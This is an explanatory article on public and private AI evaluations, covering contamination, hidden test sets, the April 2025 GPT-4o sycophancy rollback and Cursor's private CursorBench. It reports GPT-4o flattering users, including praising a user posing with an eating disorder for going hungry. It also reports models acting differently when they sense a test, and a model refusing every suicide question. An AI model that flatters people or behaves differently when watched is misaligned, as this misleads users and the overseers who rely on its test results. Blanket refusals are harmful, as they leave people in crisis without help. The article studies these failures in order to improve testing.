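# Private and Public AI Evaluations: Competitive Advantage, Secrecy and Safety

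## What a test consists of and who can see it

An AI evaluation, or test, is a set of tasks for an AI system and a rule for scoring what the system does. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run tests throughout development, and so do companies that build products on those models. A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing several systems or successive versions of one system. Anyone can download and run many of the best-known benchmarks. But most tests are internal. Companies write them to inform their own decisions, and outsiders rarely see more than a score.

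Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers customers' messages for online shops. Its engineers have built a good test for it, consisting of 200 difficult support conversations and a grader, a program that scores how the assistant handles each one. If the company published the test, buyers could compare the assistant with its competitors and researchers could look for flaws in the scoring. But rivals would also get the engineers' work for free, and developers might train the next generation of models on the conversations. Whether the company should publish the test or keep it private depends on which part it would release, and to whom.

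### The parts of a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a test much like this one, in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. That situation, with its criteria for success, is one task, and each attempt at it is a trial. Engineers run several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. The transcript records everything the assistant wrote and did. The outcome is the state of the shop's database afterwards, which may show no refund even if the assistant said it had issued one.

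Several graders then score the trial. A second language model uses a rubric (a written marking scheme) to judge from the transcript whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the shop's actual policy. Ordinary code checks that the database shows a processed refund, that the assistant verified the customer's identity, that the refund was within the limit of 100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns.

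Someone still has to combine hundreds of these verdicts into a score. If an assistant succeeds in 75% of trials, and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding in all of three trials is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of succeeding in at least one is about 98%. The lower figure is more useful to a shop that needs the assistant to work every time, while a company advertising the assistant might prefer the higher one.

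*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, divides the parts of a test into content and design. Content is the questions or prompts, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the procedure that combines individual marks into one number. Design is the construct (the ability or quality that the test should measure) and the evidence that scores track it. For the support company, the conversations and the graders are content. The company could publish the design without releasing any conversations, in a document explaining what it counts as good support, where the conversations came from, and whether assistants with higher scores draw fewer complaints.

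The line between content and design is blurred. Truong and colleagues put the matching rule under content in their definition but later list "scoring criteria" under design. In practice, a company can say that it grades empathy and accuracy without sharing the exact rubric, and the dispute is usually about how much detail to give.

A company can also disclose its testing software and its results separately. The software, which engineers call the evaluation harness, gives the model instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the transcripts and applies the graders. Some harnesses are open source, so a company can use public software to run secret questions. The settings matter as much as the software. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European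 Union, tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates and the scoring configuration, because people may be unable to interpret or reproduce the logs later without them.

"Results" can mean a single percentage or every transcript. A percentage is hard to interpret without its margin of error. If the assistant passes 80% of 200 conversations, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 74% to 86%, so a reader could not tell whether a rival product that scored 83% is better.

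### Four arrangements

Applied to the support test, the main ways of combining these disclosures look like this:

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Everything private | Nothing, perhaps not even that the test exists | Nothing |
| Results only | "Our assistant resolves 80% of difficult cases" | Whether the figure changes between releases |
| Public design, hidden content | What the test measures, how the company built it, the scores, perhaps a sample conversation | Whether the test suits the claim made from it |
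| Everything public | All 200 conversations, the graders, the software and the scores | The whole result, by running the test again |

Truong and colleagues recommend making a test's design public and keeping its content hidden. They place HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite that publishes its prompts, model outputs and scoring scripts, at the open end of the spectrum. They place SEAL near the closed end, as it is a set of leaderboards that the data company Scale AI runs on undisclosed questions.

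Many tests fall between the rows of the table. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes benchmarks with two sets of questions, a public one on which developers can measure their progress and a private one for a later, formal evaluation. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose keeping questions secret while they are in use, then retiring and publishing them so that anyone can inspect them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers publish a single example from a private test, which gives readers an idea of its difficulty and keeps much of the protection of secrecy.

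It also matters whom a test is kept secret from. To test a rival's model over the internet, the support company must send it the conversations. Truong and colleagues point out that the provider may log these conversations, which can then end up in training data. Exam boards have much less of this problem because human candidates forget most of what they read. One remedy is to test the model in a closed environment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), has launched a programme called AITE that does this, using unseen data and models volunteered by their developers. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it publishes the results and protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. This arrangement requires developers to trust NIST with their models and data owners to trust it with their questions.

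### Who wants to see what

Product teams mostly want a test that runs quickly and resembles their own customers' problems. Anthropic's guide says that when a stronger model comes out, teams with tests can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of checking. This claim is based on a vendor's experience, without measurements, but it is plausible, and teams can get this benefit while keeping their tests private.

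A rival with access to the 200 conversations would learn where support assistants tend to fail, which is expensive to find out. It could also train its own model on them, because a task with an automatic grader can serve as a training environment. The model attempts the task, the grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Customers care whether the product works on their own messages. Truong and colleagues write that end users value reliability and satisfaction more than leaderboard rank and prefer independent evaluations, which a seller's own score cannot replace. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. These readers may have to choose between two products whose scores can't be compared.

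Researchers want the test content because they cannot study individual errors or repeat a result without it. Regulators need evidence solid enough to act on. The International Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that the score should reflect the ability being tested rather than a fault in the set-up, that it should carry over to real use, and that a second team should be able to obtain it. A regulator could check most of this while the questions stay hidden from everyone else.

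Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models, depend on published tests. The Network expects most of them to begin with a survey of public benchmarks. If every company with a good test kept it private, these evaluators would have to write their own or do without.

### Three reasons for secrecy

A company that declines to publish a test may be protecting a commercial advantage, keeping the test's scores valid, or preventing the spread of dangerous knowledge. People who argue about private tests often conflate these reasons, which differ in who must not see the test and for how long.

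A company can have a commercial reason to hide a test from rivals. That reason can apply to the design and results as well as the questions, since competitors could learn what the company considers worth fixing even from a list of what it measures. The reason weakens once rivals have built an equivalent test, and it does little to justify refusing a regulator who promises confidentiality.

Hiding a test's content from anyone who trains the models under test, including the company's own engineers, helps keep scores valid. The main worry is contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers reach a model's training data. Suppose the assistant would handle 60% of unfamiliar conversations correctly, but it has trained on 50 of the 200 test conversations and gets all of those right. It now scores 70%, but its customers will notice no improvement. This can happen without anyone cheating,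 because developers train large models on much of the public internet. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 observation that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems make a small sample, but the split is hard to explain without contamination. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found over 45% overlap between question-answering benchmarks and training text.

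Training to the test means changing a model to raise its score on a known test without an equal gain in what the test should measure. It does not require a leak. For example, if the rubric rewards empathy, the support company can teach its assistant to open every reply with an apology.

The usual defence against both is a hidden test set, or holdout, made up of items that the developers of the tested systems never see. The same idea applies inside a company. The International Network advises evaluators who adjust prompts and settings to do so on one portion of the questions and to report scores only on another. Following its rule of thumb, an evaluator with 200 conversations might use five for exploration and 150 for tuning, and leave the other 45 unseen until the final run.

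Truong and colleagues also use economic theory to explain why hiding helps. A developer chooses where to put its effort and is rewarded according to how the resulting model scores on the benchmark. If it knows that refunds count for 90% of the score and tone for 10%, it will put its effort into refunds. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied a scheme in which the evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and picks between them at random, so that a risk-averse developer has to work on both measures. They showed that this can beat the best transparent scheme when such a developer also knows more than the evaluator about which measure it can improve most easily. Under other assumptions, the result can reverse. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that a hidden scoring rule can make judgements less accurate, particularly when the evaluator does not know what the people being evaluated believe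 the rule to be.

Hidden test sets are popular, but how much they achieve in practice is unsettled. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with a public and a private half, found a correlation of about 0.97 between scores on the two halves across 47 model configurations, and no model's score was visibly inflated on the public questions. Publishing a test therefore does not automatically spoil it, although the result might differ after the questions have been public for a few years. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five types of contamination and concludes that a hidden set deals with one of them. That count deserves some caution, because two outside coders who applied the scheme reached a median agreement of only 0.21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

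A holdout also does not prevent selective reporting. The support company could test ten versions of its assistant in private and announce only the best score, and *LLM Olympiad* observes that closed benchmarks do not remove the incentive to do so. Wohnig and colleagues object that a private test gives its owner sole control over access, updates and scoring.

When a test contains dangerous knowledge, the company must hide it even from people who may never train or test a model. A question about making a virus spread more easily, with the correct answer attached, teaches anyone who reads it how to do so. Wohnig and colleagues propose publishing tests after they are retired, which works well for refund conversations but would release the dangerous content here. This reason for secrecy applies to few support tests, and a company that cites "safety" to withhold one is probably protecting something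 else.

### Tests of capability and tests of behaviour

The effect of a leak also depends on the kind of test. Capability tests measure how well a model can perform a task, while behaviour tests (the International Network calls them propensity evaluations) measure how likely it is to act in a certain way. For example, a capability test could measure whether the assistant can process a refund correctly, and a behaviour test could measure how often it invents a refund policy when a customer shouts at it. A very capable assistant may still do badly on the behaviour test.

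A model may score low on a capability test because of a clumsy prompt, even if it has the ability being tested. Evaluators therefore try to draw out its real ability, which they call elicitation. Elicitation matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a developer welcomes a low score and has little incentive to try harder.

A behaviour test can give a misleading result even when the model has memorised no answers. The Network warns that a model may behave differently when cues in the input suggest a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. It adds that a transcript with no mention of testing does not rule this out. A published scenario that reaches the training data could plausibly become such a cue, and the model would then treat the shouting customer correctly in the test but not in real use.

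Behaviour tests are also open to plain memorisation. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate between people when acting, publishes one set of profiles for development and withholds another for evaluation, on the ground that a benchmark with public answers ends up measuring memorisation. Each profile carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if anyone edits the profile, and the paper describes how a third party can audit the withheld set without reading it. According to the paper, this arrangement guards against contamination but not every form of gaming, and only for entries the benchmark's maintainers can rerun themselves.

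## Internal tests in product development: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Product teams write most internal tests to find out whether their latest change made the product better. In April 2025 OpenAI ran several kinds of internal checks on a ChatGPT update, released it, and began withdrawing it four days later because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company then published two accounts that show in unusual detail how a developer weighs its own test results.

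### The development loop

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a primer for business leaders, divides evaluation into three stages: specify, measure and improve. OpenAI sells the models its readers would test, and its evidence for the method is its own experience. OpenAI also acknowledges that there is no definitive process yet. But the steps are concrete enough to apply to the support assistant with its 200 test conversations.

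The work starts with a small team that includes engineers and people who know the job, who at the support company would be experienced support agents. The team writes down the assistant's purpose in plain terms, lists the decisions the assistant has to make during a conversation (such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund or whether a human should take over), and defines success for each one.

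Next, the team reads 50 to 100 outputs from an early version, sorts the failures by type and counts each type. Suppose it reads 80 conversations and finds 30 failures. In 14 the assistant misread the refund policy, in nine it asked for details the customer had already given, and in seven it promised a call that nobody would make. The engineers now know where to start and can compare these counts with the next version's.

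The team also builds what OpenAI calls a golden set, which pairs dozens of example inputs with the outputs that the company's best experts would want. The engineers then test the assistant in conditions close to real use, with examples from real conversations where possible, and add rare cases in which a mistake would have serious consequences.

Experts can't read every output of every version, so a language model does some of the grading. OpenAI advises experts to audit this grader regularly and to read the system's logs themselves. The audit matters because grading errors can distort measured progress. If the assistant's true success rate rises from 60% to 63%, but the grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of conversations, the measured scores are 58% and 60.4%, a fifth less than the real gain. A grader with a consistent preference, such as for longer replies, can even show a gain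 where there is none.

After release, the company logs inputs, outputs and outcomes, samples the logs on a schedule, and sends ambiguous or costly cases to experts. The company adds their verdicts to the test, so the next version has to handle recent customer failures as well as the older cases. The new cases are often hard, so they can lower the score of an assistant that has not changed. The team therefore has to run the old version on the enlarged test before comparing it with the new one. OpenAI adds that the data a company collects this way is hard for others to copy.

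### How many conversations a test needs

Before a release, the team wants to know whether the new version is better. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 63% would be worth having, since a company that handles 10,000 conversations a day would have 300 fewer failures each day. Detecting a gain that small takes a larger test than most people would guess.

By convention, a team might accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when the versions are equally good (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real (the power). The number of items it needs is then roughly

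n ≈ 7.85 × V / d²

where d is the gain, here 0.03, and V measures how much chance variation affects the comparison. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the points on the normal curve that correspond to the chosen significance and power.

If each version answers a separate sample of conversations, V is the sum of the two versions' variances, 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.473, and the formula gives roughly 4,130 conversations per version. If both versions instead answer the same conversations and their results differ on only 10% of them, a 3-point gain means that the new version does better on 6.5% of the conversations and worse on 3.5%. V is then 0.10 − 0.03², or about 0.099, and the test needs roughly 865 conversations. Slightly fuller formulas give about 4,200 and 870.

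Testing both versions on the same conversations requires fewer conversations, because the versions tend to agree on unusually easy or hard ones, which then favour neither side. Among 870 shared conversations, the versions would disagree on about 87, with the new version winning about 57 and the old version about 30.

With only 200 conversations, the smallest gain the support company could reliably detect is about 6 points if both versions answered the same conversations, and about 13 points if it used separate samples. Reading 50 to 100 outputs is therefore useful for discovering what is going wrong but unreliable for confirming a small improvement.

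The team also has to keep everything else the same. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that a trivial formatting change to MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, could shift accuracy by about 5%. Relabelling the options from (A) to (1) is one such change. The finding is for 2023 models, but a shift of that size would obscure the gain in this example.

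Detecting rare failures requires even more test items. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in a thousand, a test of 870 conversations has a 42% chance of including no examples of it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a failure that reached one in a thousand of them would have affected half a million people.

The failure that April was not especially rare, though, and users noticed it within days. OpenAI would probably have missed it even if it had run its existing tests on ten times as many prompts, because it had no release test for that behaviour.

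### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, explains how the company updates GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Engineers take a base model and train it on good responses written by people or other models. They then apply reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These reflect whether the model's responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. How the company weights these signals shapes the model's character.

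The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using customer feedback, fresher data and changes to memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations). One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

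Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as complimenting users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the case, recounts a Bloomberg report in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and the model praised them for going hungry.

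OpenAI believes the thumbs data probably amplified the problem, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It is less sure about memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases, though its evidence did not show that this happened generally. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from the same week, says more simply that the company put too much weight on short-term feedback. These explanations are compatible, but neither account reports an experiment that removes one change at a time to see which mattered.

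### What the checks showed

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are stored sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but those that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, with some questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. They were not mainly designed for cases such as an ordinary user seeking encouragement to quit a job on impulse. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

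OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users who tried the update seemed to like it.

The trial results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had in effect unintentionally trained the model to do well in the trials. Training had rewarded responses that earned a thumbs-up, and thumbs-up ratings are among the measures OpenAI uses in such trials. A more flattering model would therefore do well in both training and the trials.

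Later experiments suggest that other measures of popularity would have had the same weakness. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which some people discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model and others with a more candid one. Those who used the sycophantic model were less inclined to apologise, more convinced they were right, and more likely to say they would use the model again. Developers who judged a model by return visits would therefore count the sycophancy as an improvement.

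OpenAI's expert testers had the best evidence. These are experienced staff who know the Model Spec well and talk to each new model, a practice the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had not told them to look specifically for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

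OpenAI had good scores and satisfied users, but some testers felt a vague unease. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. A company that blocked every update whose tone somebody disliked would release few, and the testers had no agreed way to express how serious their doubts were. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and A/B results look good.

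The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. The Algorithmic Bridge reproduces what appears to be the edit, which replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

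Outsiders have only the company's word for much of this. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the first account as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good postmortem of a service outage. The company was candid about the decision in the second account, but it did not include scores from the offline tests or the A/B trial in either account, so readers cannot judge how strong the favourable evidence was.

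### The missing test

OpenAI says that none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although its own rules already covered the subject. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec has a whole section on why the model should not be sycophantic. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but this work had not yet become part of the release process.

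Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, returned to the case in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). He argued that OpenAI had not run the right tests and should definitely have had one for sycophancy.

OpenAI might have been able to borrow a test for sycophancy, since research on the problem was already public. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case cites a 2023 Anthropic study which found that preference models, which stand in for human ratings during training, often favour persuasively written sycophantic answers. This is close to what went wrong at OpenAI two years later. A rough test was also easy to make. On 30 April, five days after the rollout finished, Thacker (2025) published one in *Introducing the Glazing Score* that checks, for example, whether a model will validate obviously irrational beliefs, though by then he knew what to look for.

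It is less clear that a test from before April would have caught the problem. Myra Cheng, who co-authored a later benchmark, told VentureBeat that previous work had looked only at factual agreement or explicit beliefs. Such a test might check whether a model agrees when a user insists that a wrong answer to a sum is right. A model could pass that test and still praise a user's plan to stop speaking to their family.

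Adler also questioned what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. He tested ChatGPT himself after the rollback and called the results "extremely weird". So OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy with methods that others had published, but the model might have passed. Putting sycophancy on the release checklist might have helped more, because the expert testers would then have known what to look for.

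### Sycophancy tests in later releases

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and claimed substantial improvements on sycophancy in its report on a trial in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models (OpenAI, 2025).

*Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, on the benchmark-collecting website Wizwand, lists prevalence scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for gpt-5-main and 4 for gpt-5-thinking (lower is better). The two gpt-5 scores are 64% and 72% lower than GPT-4o's. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists changes for gpt-5-main of −0.69 among free users and −0.75 among paying users. If these are proportions, as they appear to be, sycophancy in actual use fell by 69% and 75%.

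The A/B figures are more interesting because they measure sycophancy itself, whereas in April OpenAI had relied on whether people liked the model. The reductions on stored prompts and in real use are also similar in size, which suggests that the offline test reflects what happens in practice. But Wizwand's tables don't include the prompts or the rubric, and a score of 5.2 means little unless readers know what the grader counted as sycophantic.

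An average can also hide large differences between subjects. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two subjects Anthropic described as exceptions. These figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's, since the companies may define sycophancy differently, but they show that the choice of subjects greatly affects the result. A team that drew its test prompts mainly from coding and office work would get a reassuring score but learn little about the conversations in which flattery can do the most damage.

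### What single-prompt tests miss

Many safety tests send a model one message and grade one reply. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, makes recommendations based on the company's experience. It covers tests of behaviour rather than capability, and points out that when a developer calls a model "safer than its predecessor", this means only that the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

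One of the paper's criticisms concerns conversations that gradually change direction. According to the paper, quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question seems harmless, but together they become preparation for a romance scam.

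Anthropic recommends that a second model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes, so that conversations can develop differently each time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate. Even a model that replies appropriately to 98% of messages would pass only 90% of five-message conversations and 67% of twenty-message ones, if its failures were independent. The real figures could be lower when a user deliberately escalates, because later messages are then harder than earlier ones.

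Sycophancy can also build up over time. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Testing a model with a single prompt can reveal whether it praises a foolish business plan, but not whether it becomes more agreeable over weeks of conversation with somebody who is lonely or angry, especially if it retains what that person said before.

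The scoring rule can also mislead. A model that refuses every question about suicide will score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it will give people in crisis no help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers. It also warns about using language models as graders, which, according to Business Standard's account of the paper, may overlook harmful information, favour long replies, prefer models from their own developer, or pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. If a company uses one of its own models to grade another, the grader may be lenient about habits the two share.

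### Fast feedback and shared blind spots

For everyday development, a team's own tests have advantages that are hard to get from public ones. In 2023, Anthropic described its difficulties with evaluations, including HELM, a Stanford suite that could take months to evaluate a new model. HELM had to prompt all models in the same way, so it did not use the text format Claude had been trained on, and Anthropic thought the results gave a misleading impression of its model. An internal test can use the right format and produce a score the same afternoon. It is also particularly good at keeping old mistakes from returning. Once the support company has added a misread refund policy to its test, every later version of the assistant has to get that case right.

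The loop is worse at catching failures that nobody on the team regards as failures. Suppose the support company's experts consider warmth the most important part of good service. When they read their 100 outputs, they will count a gushing reply as a success. The reference set will then contain gushing replies, the automatic grader will reward them, and an audit will show that the grader's scores match the experts' own. Because every check rests on the same opinion of what a good reply looks like, adding more conversations would make the measurement more precise without correcting that opinion.

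Anthropic nearly made a similar mistake with BBQ, a public test of social bias whose scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Some of its models scored 0, which pleased the team until one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions. The models were not answering them. A company can sometimes catch flaws in its own testing, but it helped that this colleague had spent months thinking about how the test could go wrong, and most teams will not employ the author of the benchmark they are using.

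A company can improve its chances of finding gaps in its tests by publishing what it tests for, even if it keeps the prompts private. The Model Spec was already public in April 2025. If OpenAI had also published a list of the behaviours it checked before each update, anyone could have compared the two and asked why the Model Spec had a section on sycophancy but the list had no test for it. Perhaps nobody would have made the comparison. But rivals would have learned little from the list, since they could already read in the Model Spec how OpenAI wanted its model to behave.

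## A private benchmark as a commercial advantage: CursorBench

Publishing tests would reveal more than publishing a list of the behaviours they test, especially when a company builds the tests from records of real work. Cursor, which sells a programming tool of the same name, has published an unusual amount about CursorBench, its private benchmark built from such records. Cursor's users give instructions to an AI agent that reads and edits their code, and they can choose between models from Anthropic, Google and other suppliers. Cursor also trains its own models, so CursorBench ranks them against its suppliers' models.

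### How Cursor builds and runs the test

When Cursor announced Composer, its first agent model, in 2025, it described CursorBench as a set of real requests from its own engineers and researchers, each paired with a hand-curated solution. Cursor has since made collection more automatic. Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a feature called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. Each match provides a task and a solution that a developer kept. Many of the tasks come from Cursor's internal code, which models from other companies are unlikely to have seen in training.

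*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) gives an example. A developer complains that a job reported failure after three attempts, although the second and third had succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs and fix it. The logs contain unrelated warnings that could mislead the agent. The cause is a build tool that mistranslates one line of code, so an error from an earlier attempt persists and reappears at the end.

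CursorBench tasks typically have short descriptions but require large code changes. The median description has 390 characters and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench, a public test of bug fixing. Because a short request allows several good solutions, Cursor uses AI agents as graders. Cursor also has smaller tests for other behavior, such as whether a model leaves the code alone when the developer has only asked a question.

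Jain writes that Cursor refreshes the tasks every few months. Version 3.0 covered editing, bug fixing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Later versions added planning, code review and much longer jobs, so scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Composer 2 scored 61.3% on version 3, while Composer 2.5 scored 27.7% on version 4.0, even though Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* calls the newer model a substantial improvement.

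Cursor also compares CursorBench results with live use, where it tracks several signals of whether the agent is helping developers and runs controlled experiments. One experiment removed the agent's semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. According to Jain, CursorBench rankings match the live measures more closely than public benchmarks do. This is the best argument for the test, but Jain does not name the signals. If they mostly record whether developers liked an answer, they could have the same weakness as ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings.

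Cursor publishes CursorBench scores but still keeps the tasks private, apart from a few samples. Its leaderboard now names every model and lists its results at several effort levels, with the average cost, tokens and steps per task. The company disclosed less in 2025. In *Composer*, a Hacker News thread started by leerob, a commenter called cwyers complained that Cursor had lumped rival models' scores together on a benchmark it would not release.

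### Ranking its own suppliers

These are some of the percentage scores Cursor published with Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model. Terminal-Bench is a public test of command-line work.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
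| Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |

Composer 2 ranks second on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, but fourth on SWE-bench Multilingual and third on Terminal-Bench. Cursor's training added 25 points to the CursorBench score of Kimi, the model Composer 2 is built on, but only about 9 and 14 points to its scores on the two public tests. An innocent explanation is that Cursor trained the model for the work its customers do, and CursorBench measures that work. Training to the test would produce the same pattern, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart without seeing the tasks.

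Outsiders also can't check the grading. Cursor Blame finds code that an agent wrote, so many of the reference solutions probably began as a model's output. A grader that compares answers with these solutions may favour the model that produced them, or one that writes similar code. Jain does not say which models wrote the solutions, which model grades the answers, or how often the graders agree with human engineers.

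The harness can also make a large difference to scores. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness it uses for the test, while its suppliers presumably trained their models mostly in others. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8% on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's own report, although part of the gap arose because OpenAI's safety filters refused three tasks, which Cursor counted as failures. Cursor's harness is the right one for a developer choosing a model to use in Cursor, but the ranking may not hold in other harnesses.

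In March the research team wrote that drawing tasks from internal sessions avoided contamination completely. Within months, contamination occurred in Grok 4.5, a model that Cursor built with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. A footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage of unclear size on CursorBench. Cursor left the score out and said it had removed the data for future models. The disclosure was honest, and outsiders would have struggled to discover the problem. The incident also shows a general weakness of privately owned tests, because the owner is the developer with the easiest access to the hidden material.

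Cursor's conflict of interest has since grown. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company in August 2026, so Cursor now ranks its owner's Grok models against those of other companies. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the date to stop supplying Cursor with models, citing doubts that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also said that Cursor would not get its next model, Astra. The leaderboard of 1 December has no row for any GPT-6 model, and nobody outside Cursor can run the private tasks to produce the missing scores.

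The rankings show little sign that Cursor is rigging the test. On Cursor's leaderboard of 8 November, Composer 2.5 ranked 73rd of 81 entries. In December the best Grok entry ranked 22nd of 53 and scored 48.6%, while the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, scored 65.4%.

Smaller distortions would be harder to see. Between those two dates, Cursor modified some problems and gave agents more time. The lead of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 over Grok 4.7, both at extra high effort, fell from 6.8 points to 1.3. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, gained more than Grok did, so the change did not obviously favour the house model. Cursor warns that small differences may mean nothing, but readers cannot tell whether either shift was more than chance because the leaderboard gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error.

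Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, also lists CursorBench scores. It copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they do not count as a second measurement.

### Usage data and the choice of model

The data behind a private benchmark could give a company an edge. A new competitor could pay programmers to invent tasks, but would struggle to imitate the vague requests that developers type while working. Publishing CursorBench would give the competitor a good sample of these requests, along with pieces of Cursor's source code.

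A copy of CursorBench's tasks would not include later sessions. Cursor changed the tasks four times between March and December 2026, so a copy would probably be out of date within a year. Cursor gets new sessions for as long as developers use its product, whether or not it publishes the old ones.

Cursor's data is probably harder for a start-up to match than for Anthropic or OpenAI, which have their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and presumably learn similar things from them. Cursor also sends its tasks to its suppliers' models when it tests them, so the tasks are less secret from the largest AI companies than from a start-up.

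A good private test also helps a company choose between models quickly. Cursor used internal evaluations to select Kimi K2.5 as the basis for Composer 2. One measured how well each candidate predicted the text of Cursor's private code. A competitor without such tests has to rely on public scores or wait for user complaints.

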